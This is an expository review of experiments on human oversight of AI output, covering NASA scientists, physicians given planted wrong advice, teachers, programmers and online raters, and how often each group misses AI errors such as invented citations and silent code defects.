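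Another likely reason is that expertise doesn't help scientists notice this kind of error. A false claim about a scientist's own paper conflicts with something they remember, but few people know a paper's digital identifier by heart, so reviewers find a mistake in one only if they decide to look it up. The scientist who noticed the wrong name did not need to look anything up, which fits this explanation.

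The kind of question also affected which errors the scientists reported. Martin-Boyle and colleagues sorted all 188 questions from the two phases into 11 types. For questions about research methods, 59% of the reported errors were incorrect or incomplete answers. Invented material made up 15% of the reported errors for questions asking for a critical evaluation and 14% for those asking the system to confirm a fact. Some types had very few questions, and only nine questions asked the system to confirm a fact. These figures also leave out errors nobody noticed, so they probably understate how often the system invented citations.

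### How much credit the inventory deserves

The table shows how many scientists noticed each type of error, so it does not give the share of errors they caught. A scientist who noticed one misinterpretation and missed five counts the same as one who noticed all six. Each scientist also had different papers, questions and answers, and nobody independently established how many errors the answers contained. A zero could mean that every scientist overlooked that type of error or that the answers contained none.

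The study has no false alarm rate either, and some of the complaints were matters of preference. Some scientists wanted comprehensive technical detail, while others called the same level of detail wordy.

The number for citation details, the most striking result, is also uncertain. The table shows that eight of the ten scientists noted them with the inventory, but the researchers name only five in the text. The table and text agree for several other types of error. Citation details had the largest gain of any type with either number, but the gain is smaller if only five scientists noted them.

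A bigger problem is that the scientists always used the inventory after they had read the answers once. They might have found more errors on a second reading without any help, and there was no control group to test this.

The pattern of gains still gives some reason to credit the inventory, because a second look alone should have helped with many types of error, not mainly one. Eight of the error types that the inventory covered were each noted by one scientist unaided. With the inventory, eight more scientists noted errors in citation details (five more, according to the text), while none of the other seven types gained more than two scientists. The inventory asked whether the authors, year, title, venue and identifier in each citation were correct, which gives a reviewer a clear reason to look them up.

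But the answers may have contained more false citations than, say, notation errors. In that case, scientists would have found more of them on any second look. Having some scientists look again without the inventory would help separate these explanations.

The scientists also found the inventory tiring. Applying all 31 printed questions to all 12 answers would have required 372 judgements. Even over the entire two hours, that is about three a minute, so many could only have been quick impressions. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest leaving some of the checks to software, which a later section covers.

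The researchers also report that all seven categories of the schema came up again in the unaided reviews, and take this as a sign that experts' feedback is consistent. However, they coded those reviews themselves and used their existing codes where they applied, which made some agreement likely.

The results may not generalise well to other people or newer models. The participants were ten scientists and engineers from one research centre, a small and fairly uniform group. Some of the errors also came from the limits of the system. For example, one of its answers was that a paper did not give certain numerical results, although they were in a table on page 8. Newer models are better at reading tables and figures, so they should make fewer errors of this kind.

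The scientists' reviewing habits are more likely to carry over to newer models than the errors are. Someone who does not check an old model's citations has no obvious reason to start checking a better model's. If a newer model invents fewer citations, each invented one may be harder to notice, as rare cancers were for the radiologists described earlier.

### A near-best case for expertise

The scientists were in most ways well placed to catch errors. They had written the papers and chosen the questions, they knew their task was to find faults, and the answers contained many. Someone who asks a model about an unfamiliar paper lacks these advantages, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues worry particularly about early-career researchers and people working across disciplines. If authors overlook a type of error in answers about their own papers, other readers probably overlook it too.

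Reviewers also behave differently when nobody has asked them to look for errors. In a study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, 11 PhD students and five postdoctoral researchers spent half an hour on research tasks they had already planned, without knowing that the study was about checking. They selectively checked summaries of papers they knew and often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking them.

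Six of the 16 noticed inaccuracies and let them pass. One saw that a summary had named the wrong version of GPT-4 but moved on because "it amounts to the same thing". That may have been sensible, since the detail did not matter for the task, but it shows that people do not always correct the errors they notice. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *PaperTrail*. Showing 26 researchers the evidence behind each claim in a model's answers lowered their trust but did not change how much they relied on the model's text.

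Authors have little advantage in checking the citation details of other people's work. They may also read the right meaning into a vague sentence because they know what it ought to say. The NASA scientists were not going to use the answers, so a missed error would have had no consequences for them. Someone about to put a reference into a grant application might check it more carefully.

### Evaluators who asked about references but did not check them

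Oliveira and colleagues found that evaluators could overlook bad references even when their form asked about references. Their December 2025 study involved six communication researchers, four doctoral candidates and two professors. One put questions to the chatbots and removed their names from the answers, three evaluated the answers, and two analysed both the answers and the evaluations. According to the text, the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's LeChat, but the overview table lists Claude and Copilot instead of DeepSeek and LeChat.

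The study had three rounds. In the first, the evaluators scored answers to ten questions about events such as the 2024 Olympics, using criteria such as correctness and depth. In the second, they evaluated answers to seven everyday problems, using 20 plain questions instead of the criteria. In the third, they evaluated answers to six prompts designed to mislead, several of them about things that did not exist, and just had to say whether each answer had any errors or omissions.

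One question in the second round was "Are the references provided real?" DeepSeek's answer about the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal had 48 missing sources, yet its average score was close to five out of five. According to the analysts, none of the evaluators mentioned the 48 sources, though one wrote that some references were absent and that the two available ones were credible.

The evaluators tended to treat long answers and many references as signs of quality, and they criticised some short answers that were clear and complete. One prompt asked for a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom but allowed travel only in mid-May. LeChat suggested festivals that would already be over and mentioned only at the end that the blossom has usually finished by mid-May. All three evaluators rated the answer as relevant.

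In the third round, the evaluators reported problems in more than 55% of cases, but the analysts sometimes found problems the evaluators had missed. Gemini described the outcomes of an AI summit in Brussels that never took place, citing credible references on related topics, and not all of the evaluators noticed. As in the NASA study, the share of errors the evaluators caught is unknown because nobody counted all the errors in advance.

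The study provides little evidence about domain experts, since the evaluators were academics but not specialists in blackouts, bus refunds or travel to Japan. There were only three evaluators, and the analysts used their own judgement to decide what counted as an error. Both groups reported an overwhelming mental load.

Still, both studies asked people about references and got very different results, perhaps partly because the questions were worded differently. The NASA inventory listed the parts of a citation to check, while Oliveira and colleagues asked for a score from "never" to "always". An evaluator can give such a score from a general impression, but has to look up a digital identifier to know whether it is correct. The NASA scientists also knew the literature and had a researcher in the session with them, so the wording may have mattered less than it appears.

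## Experiments in which physicians receive wrong advice

Physicians often follow wrong advice from a language model, even after training in how such models fail. Most of the advice is right, though, so it tends to help them on average. Researchers have measured both effects by giving physicians cases with known answers and advice that is sometimes wrong. This avoids a problem in the NASA study, where nobody knew how many errors the answers contained.

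### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, a physician reads a vignette, a short written case with a patient's history, symptoms and test results. The physician also sees a model's advice and chooses a diagnosis or treatment, which the researchers score against an answer key.

Some researchers randomly assign physicians to receive right or wrong advice on the same cases. Any large difference in scores is then probably due to the advice, but the researchers don't know what each physician would have answered alone. Others record each physician's answer before and after the advice, as RAIR and RSR require. This shows which right answers the physician abandoned, but without a comparison group, some of the changes may come from looking at the case again, as in the NASA study.

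### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups of 22. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional resources. One group received the recommendations unaltered, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes.

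The model was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but its age matters less than usual because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

| Measure | No planted errors | Errors planted in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

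These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include three cases where both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three was twice the average, or about 28 points on the reasoning score and 37 points for the top-choice diagnosis. Qazi and colleagues did not report these estimates. The estimates would be too high if physicians who spotted a planted error then distrusted good advice on other cases and lost points there.

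According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for physicians, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The planted errors could hardly have affected the rest. Dividing the 37-point drop in top-choice accuracy by 0.7 suggests that a wrong recommendation lowered accuracy by about 52 points among physicians who consulted ChatGPT. Because the study had so few physicians, the same calculation gives a range of 29 to 76 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

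The way the researchers marked the reasoning score probably explains why it fell less. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned points for naming three plausible diagnoses, listing the findings for and against them, and proposing next steps. A physician who settled on the planted diagnosis could still earn points by listing the right one second and ordering a sensible test, which in a clinic might have revealed the mistake.

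The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent over-reliance, but it cannot show whether the training reduced over-reliance because every participant was trained. The same research group later tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which a later section covers.

It also had no group without advice, so it could not show whether wrong advice made physicians less accurate than they would have been alone. A physician who did not know the answer would do well with right advice and badly with wrong advice, but might have done just as badly with none. An older experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) included this comparison, though its AI was not a language model. As AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, describes it, clinicians in 13 states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung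 disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. McKnight's Senior Living reports that the 457 clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. When the AI gave no explanations, a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. Most of the 14.2-point gap between the two models therefore came from the biased model making clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

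### Wrong answers with citations

The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues recorded physicians' answers before and after they saw the advice. It tested CORA, a retrieval-augmented generation system that shows the passages behind each answer. CORA searched clinical guidelines and a textbook, and Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, wrote its answers.

The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in total. They first chose an answer alone. Then they saw CORA's answer and its citations, marked each cited passage as supporting the answer or not, and made a final choice. Their invitations did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

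The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, and only one of the 46 physicians did worse overall. The published counts can also be used to calculate how the physicians did when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
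| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

Physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases when CORA was wrong (RSR 64.6%). Those who had first answered incorrectly switched to CORA's answer in 110 of 171 cases when it was right (RAIR 64.3%). Physicians were therefore about 1.8 times as likely to switch to right advice as to give up a right answer for wrong advice. This is better than deferring indiscriminately, but they still gave up about a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted.

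Only 17 of the 23 lost answers were on questions that CORA got wrong. On the other six, CORA's answer also seems to have been right, so over-reliance can't explain the change.

The physicians' opinion of the citations made a large difference.

| Situation | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician at first wrong: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
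| CORA wrong, physician at first right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The result in the bottom row is the most worrying, but it is based on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals run from 17% to 53% with a supportive citation and from 79% to 100% without one. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

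A more serious limit is that Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. The physicians judged for themselves whether the passages were supportive, after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who were unsure of their own answer may have found CORA's more convincing and then read the passages generously, while those who were certain may have dismissed both CORA's answer and the passages. Physicians' confidence in their own answers would then explain both the rating and the final choice, and the citation might have had little influence.

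Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute. If a key was out of date and CORA found a current guideline that contradicted it, a physician who sensibly switched to CORA's answer would count as misled. Nobody has shown that this happened, but with only 23 decisions in the cell, a few such questions would noticeably change the result.

Still, citations could plausibly mislead physicians. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. The published counts imply that physicians saw at least one supportive citation in about 81% of cases where CORA was right, but also in 50% of cases where it was wrong. Rejecting answers only when they had no supportive citation would have helped physicians catch half of the wrong answers, but they would also have rejected about 19% of the right ones.

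Physicians in the experiment had to judge every passage before they could continue, and the relevant sentences were highlighted. Many users of such a system would skip the citations or only glance at them. Chanda and colleagues propose to measure the effect of the citations themselves by comparing answers that have no citations with right and wrong answers whose cited passages support them, contradict them or merely match the topic.

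### Convincing explanations and visible tool use

A good explanation can also make a model's wrong answer convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment by Song and colleagues in which ten readers evaluated 100 chest imaging cases with advice from OpenAI's models. GPT-5 was given radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o was given the images themselves and was right 27% of the time.

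Readers accepted more of the model's suggestions, both right and wrong, when the explanations were better. In one case, a patient had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, with an explanation that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Overall, readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

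Physicians did better in other experiments. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes one in which their accuracy held steady even when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, 101 US radiologists made 2,020 assessments, either without a model or with one of three kinds of model output. Explanations of the model's reasoning helped them identify and correct its errors.

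These results may be compatible. An explanation can help physicians catch a mistake in a step they can check, such as a description of something visible on the scan. If every step sounds right but the model has chosen the wrong one of two similar diseases, the explanation mostly gives them reasons to agree. None of these experiments tested this directly.

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, studied an agentic model, which can use tools such as a literature search or a clinical calculator while it reasons and lets the user see the results. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases with images and ranked the final answers from three systems: OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and GPT-4o. The researchers collected the answers in June 2025, so all three are older models. The cases were hard, and even with tools o3 got only 34.9%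 of them right.

Yan and colleagues counted a wrong answer in first place as over-reliance, and a right answer in second or third place as aversion.

| Model | Wrong answers ranked first ("over-reliance") | Right answers ranked lower ("aversion") |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with tools | 23.9% (49 cases) | 4.6% (5 cases) |
| o3 without tools | 27.4% (67 cases) | 52.9% (37 cases) |

The definitions make these figures hard to interpret. The physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, so ranking an answer first does not mean they would have used it on a patient. If both versions of o3 were right and the physician preferred the one with tools, the other version's answer counted as a case of aversion, which could explain much of the 52.9%. The physicians also did not diagnose the cases themselves first, so the figures don't measure how often wrong advice made them abandon a correct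 diagnosis.

The physicians preferred the reasoning of o3 with tools in 84% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. But visible tool use did not make them much less likely to accept wrong answers. The rates of over-reliance on the two versions were 23.9% and 27.4%, a difference well within chance.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the advice

In most of these experiments, physicians never find out whether the advice was right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 223 physicians to test whether they would stop following a bad system once they saw its results.

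The physicians saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", and decided whether to give each one a drug still in development. They read that an AI had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to the drug, but the labels did not come from a language model or any other AI. After each decision, they immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

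The labels were meaningless because recovery rates were the same in both groups. In Experiment 1 the drug worked equally well for both, and in Experiment 2 it had no effect.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
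| "Lowly sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians gave the drug far more often to patients with the "highly sensitive" label and came to believe that it worked better for those patients. In Experiment 1, they withheld the drug from 44% of patients without that label, even though it was effective. Their general attitude to AI and their perception of this AI's reliability had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

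In Experiment 1, the average physician treated only about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, so the two recovery rates could easily differ by 14 points by chance. But chance can't explain why the average rating was 18.5 points higher for the "highly sensitive" group, because it would favour each label equally often.

Following the advice also limited the evidence physicians had for testing it. In Experiment 1, they left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little idea how such patients would do without the drug.

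The labels in Experiment 2 explain the gap of about 20 points between the groups, but they do not fully explain the physicians' belief in the drug. People often believe that a useless treatment works when most patients recover anyway, and the physicians rated the drug at 47.2 even for the group it supposedly suited less.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians' deference may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had been trained to follow established classifications unless they had a strong reason not to, and may have assumed that someone had already validated the system. The experiments also did not compare the AI labels with labels from a human expert, so the effect may have little to do with AI. In an older experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises,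 wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

Because the disease was invented, the physicians couldn't use their medical knowledge to reject the labels. The experiments therefore measure how well experts learn from outcomes, not how well they recognise errors in their own subject. They are most relevant to new drugs, rare diseases and other situations where physicians have little experience.

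### Does the benefit outweigh the harm?

In the CORA experiment, the advice did more good than harm if all errors count the same. Physicians corrected nearly five wrong answers for every right answer they changed to a wrong one. To cancel the benefit, each new error would have to do about five times as much damage, on average, as each corrected error would have done. That could happen if, for example, the new errors were missed melanomas and the corrected ones were misdiagnosed mild rashes, but the researchers did not weigh answers by their consequences.

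The net effect of advice also depends on how often the model is right. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions. Its advice raised accuracy by about 16 points when right and lowered it by about 18 points when wrong. A worse model's advice would still help on average if physicians treated it the same way and it was right more than about 53% of the time. Half of the recommendations in one of Qazi's groups contained planted errors, so that trial shows how wrong advice can affect physicians but not how ChatGPT affects them on average.

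An accurate system rarely gives wrong advice, so it puts few of physicians' right answers at risk. In a trial of a specialised pathology model (not a language model), *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations. The equivalent figure for CORA is 3.1%. These percentages are weak evidence of how well physicians resist wrong advice, because most of the observations involved right advice.

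Under-reliance can also cost more than over-reliance. After seeing CORA's advice, physicians still got 128 answers wrong:

- In 61 cases, CORA was right but they did not switch to its answer.
- In 44 cases, both they and CORA had been wrong from the start.
- In 17 cases, they gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong.
- In six cases, they gave up a right answer that CORA shared.

Telling these physicians to be more sceptical might have saved some of the 17 answers, but it could easily have added to the 61. They would have scored higher by accepting everything CORA wrote, even though they would have lost all 48 right answers that it contradicted.

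*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports similar under-reliance in a test of a system on 82 difficult endocrinology cases. The system's first-choice diagnosis was right 57% of the time, compared with 35% for junior specialists working alone. When five of these specialists reviewed its output, each corrected only 35% to 47% of their own errors in cases where the system had given a different diagnosis. They also adopted some of the system's mistakes.

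The CORA experiment did not compare the system with other ways of looking things up, and the gain may be smaller when physicians already have good resources. An older trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found no significant improvement from access to a language model compared with conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises later trials with better results. In one, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In another (Everett and colleagues, 2026), AI improved diagnosis whether physicians saw it before or after forming their own opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of these later trials.

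*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' performance. Misleading output greatly reduced the gains. Specialists may gain less because they have fewer errors to correct. For a physician who rarely needs the advice, even a small risk of abandoning a correct diagnosis may outweigh the benefit.

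### What vignettes leave out

A vignette is much simpler than a real case because someone has already chosen the relevant facts, written them down and made sure that there is one best answer. In practice, a physician can examine the patient again, call a colleague or order another test, and may correct a wrong first diagnosis when the treatment fails. These chances to catch an error could make wrong advice less harmful than it looks in an experiment. But the physician may also be tired, interrupted and responsible for 20 other patients, which would make careful checking less likely.

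The error rate is also artificial. If wrong advice is rarer in practice, physicians might miss a larger share of it because of the low-prevalence effect described earlier. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying laboratory figures directly to practice, citing a mammography experiment, covered later, in which a simulated system was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

In these experiments, a wrong answer to a vignette harms no patient and exposes no participant to a lawsuit. In practice, the threat of a lawsuit might make a physician check more carefully, but it could also encourage deference to the AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that physicians who disagree with AI could face a greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. A physician who privately doubts a recommendation may then decide that following it is safer, and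 the experiments would not capture this pressure.

Most of the advice in these experiments also gave a single answer that the researchers could mark as right or wrong. None of the experiments measured how often physicians notice an omission, such as an allergy missing from a summary of a patient's records.

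## Experiments in which people check a model's work

The physicians in the experiments above had to diagnose patients as well as judge the model's advice. Even when checking was their main job, reviewers in three experiments missed slightly more than half of the errors. In another experiment, teachers who had the correct answers in front of them left much of the error in a wrong grade uncorrected.

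Only some of the participants were domain experts. The teachers were doing work they do every week, but many of the programmers were young and moderately skilled, and the largest study used online workers.

### The same wrong grade from an AI or a colleague

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers correct a wrong grade less when they believe an AI gave it. The 1,339 participants taught in Greek schools and had almost 20 years' experience on average. Each saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10.

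The researchers showed teachers an exercise with a grade of 5, randomly told them that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI grading system, and then asked for their own grade. The 5 was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, for which the fair grade was 8, and others saw one with a single right answer, for which the fair grade was 2.

The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' grades were from the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 in place would be three points off.

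| Grade shown | From a colleague | From an AI | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected a harsh grade less fully when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a colleague. Goulas et al. report that the remaining gap was 22% larger for the AI, which is the adjusted difference divided by the average gap for the colleague. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%.

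The label made no clear difference to lenient grades, but the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis did find a significant difference between the two situations.

Even when teachers were told that a colleague had given the harsh grade, their own grades were on average almost half as far from the fair grade as the 5 was. Labelling the harsh grade as AI-generated increased this distance by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Most of the error therefore came from teachers being drawn towards whatever grade they were shown, which fits the anchoring described earlier.

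Some teachers may have deliberately departed from the fair grade. Several mentioned in their comments that they made allowances for illness, learning difficulties or a student's family situation. This could explain why they left a failing student with more than a 2, but not why they gave a good student less than an 8.

The exercise and the grade were the same under both labels, so the experiment isolates deference to a source. The teachers saw only a number, with no explanation, so it doesn't test whether fluent text misleads people. They also didn't have to find the error, because they could work out the fair grade by counting the right answers. Real grading is harder, and Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity and tiredness could make teachers either more deferential or more independent.

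Teachers deferred more to the AI's harsh grades than to its lenient ones. The researchers suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence, but their evidence is hard to interpret. They attribute much of the effect to the AI label making the harsh grader seem more able, yet they also report that teachers considered the human grader more able in both situations. Teachers gave these opinions after choosing a grade, so they may also have been justifying their choice.

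The label had a clear effect on harsh grades among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who considered themselves good with technology (0.49). The effect was small and could easily be due to chance among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less comfortable with technology. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

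These results are less certain than Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* suggests. It presents them as among the study's most striking and quotes Megalokonomou calling them "counterintuitive and concerning". Finding a significant effect in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the confidence intervals overlap. The team is now developing training to help teachers oversee AI.

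### Planted errors in scores for teaching videos

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), the reviewers had to find the errors themselves. EduPanel is a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing, and gives a reason for each score.

Dong and colleagues recruited 12 people from universities in Taiwan with at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience. They reviewed 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, so they were probably not specialists in every subject. The reviewers first scored the videos alone on ten qualities. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The instructions warned them that the assistant could be wrong, but not that the researchers had altered some scores.

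The researchers had planted errors by moving some of EduPanel's scores at least two points up or down. They kept 26 of these for the analysis, after excluding any that a reviewer could not have verified from the video or on which the reviewers' own scores gave no clear answer. The reviewers disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time. They caught more of the scores that were too high (51%) than too low (40%), and larger errors were easier to catch:

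| Size of planted error | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

In a four-point error, the system gave the lowest possible score where it had originally given the highest, or the reverse. Reviewers still failed to object to almost half of these errors. A neutral rating counted as a miss, so some of these reviewers may have had doubts.

The effect of a 10% false alarm rate depends on how common errors are. About a quarter of the scores in this analysis were wrong, so nearly 60% of the reviewers' objections were justified. If only 20 of 1,000 scores had been wrong and the reviewers had behaved in the same way, they would have caught about nine errors and raised 98 false alarms. Someone following up their objections would soon have stopped expecting to find errors.

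Reviewers often objected to a planted error without changing their own score. They changed 21% of their scores when EduPanel's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Keeping their score was usually sensible, because they had already scored the video alone and a wrong score from EduPanel was no reason to change it. Only 17% of the changes they made in response to planted errors moved towards the error and away from the right answer, which is about 11 of 312 judgements.

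The reviewers missed many errors, but the errors did little damage to their final scores. Those scores don't include the reviewers' objections, so an organisation that kept only the final scores would not know that they had found anything wrong with the system's scores.

The correct scores were hard to determine because reviewers often disagreed when they scored alone. One researcher settled them after reading both the reviewers' ratings and EduPanel's comments. Dong and colleagues also tried other ways of setting the correct scores, including averaging the reviewers' own ratings, but the reviewers' measured ability to distinguish planted errors from correct scores hardly changed.

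### Code that passes its tests but is wrong

Programmers can both read and run a model's code, which should make errors easier to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent that wrote the code. The participants were 25 years old on average, and six described themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced.

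For two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. For another two, it had an obvious defect that made the automatic tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. For the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the tests did not catch. Participants could not move on until the tests passed, and they were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

One silent defect was in a program that added up gym members' bills but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance equal to the charge instead of zero. In another task, a program that combined overlapping classes also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and another starting at ten.

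Participants readily dealt with the obvious defects, but fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones (39%). Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, while one of 12 fixed the back-to-back classes defect. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

The researchers also traced how far people got in each of the 71 cases.

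| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this route, bringing the total fixed to 28. They failed most often at an early step, choosing what to check. In 23 cases they made only a general check, such as running the example again or asking the agent to check its own code. When a result exposed the defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. The main difficulty was therefore thinking of the right test, and telling people to check more would not necessarily help with that.

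One participant said of the automatic tests and their own test cases that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the program was supposed to ignore capital letters but the example provided did not test this. They tested it separately, and the code failed.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point more thorough for the one they fixed. They also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), though this included time spent making the repair.

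Halfway through, the researchers showed participants whether their first three solutions were right. The share of silent defects participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but their checks were better targeted. Every participant received the feedback, so the improvement could equally have come from practice.

An obvious failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as a hint. The study can't test the low-prevalence effect described earlier, because four of the six tasks contained a defect.

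In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should be true when the program runs, such as "the balance is never negative". The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, but were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall.

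### Help from a model on the questions it gets wrong

A reviewer with too little time or knowledge might ask a model for help, but the model could mislead them on exactly the questions where someone needs to correct it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions, such as whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous task.

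The 416 raters came from a pool of people who do AI-related tasks on Prolific, a recruitment website for research participants. They were not domain experts. Three people answered each question alone. Three others had help from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which offered up to three possible answers with reasons. Another three had help from Gemini 3 Flash, which divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The researchers then took the most common answer in each group of three.

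| Questions | Help from | Groups right without help | Groups right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those Sonnet got wrong | Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Those Gemini got wrong | Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| All | Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All | Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but groups with help did better on the questions the model got right (by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini) and much worse on the ones it got wrong.

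The raters who worked alone never saw a model's answer, so the fall from 36.7% to 20.6% is not a fall in the share of the model's errors that people caught, although Shi and colleagues describe it as people correcting fewer of them. A group also counted as wrong if it rejected the model's answer and chose a different wrong one.

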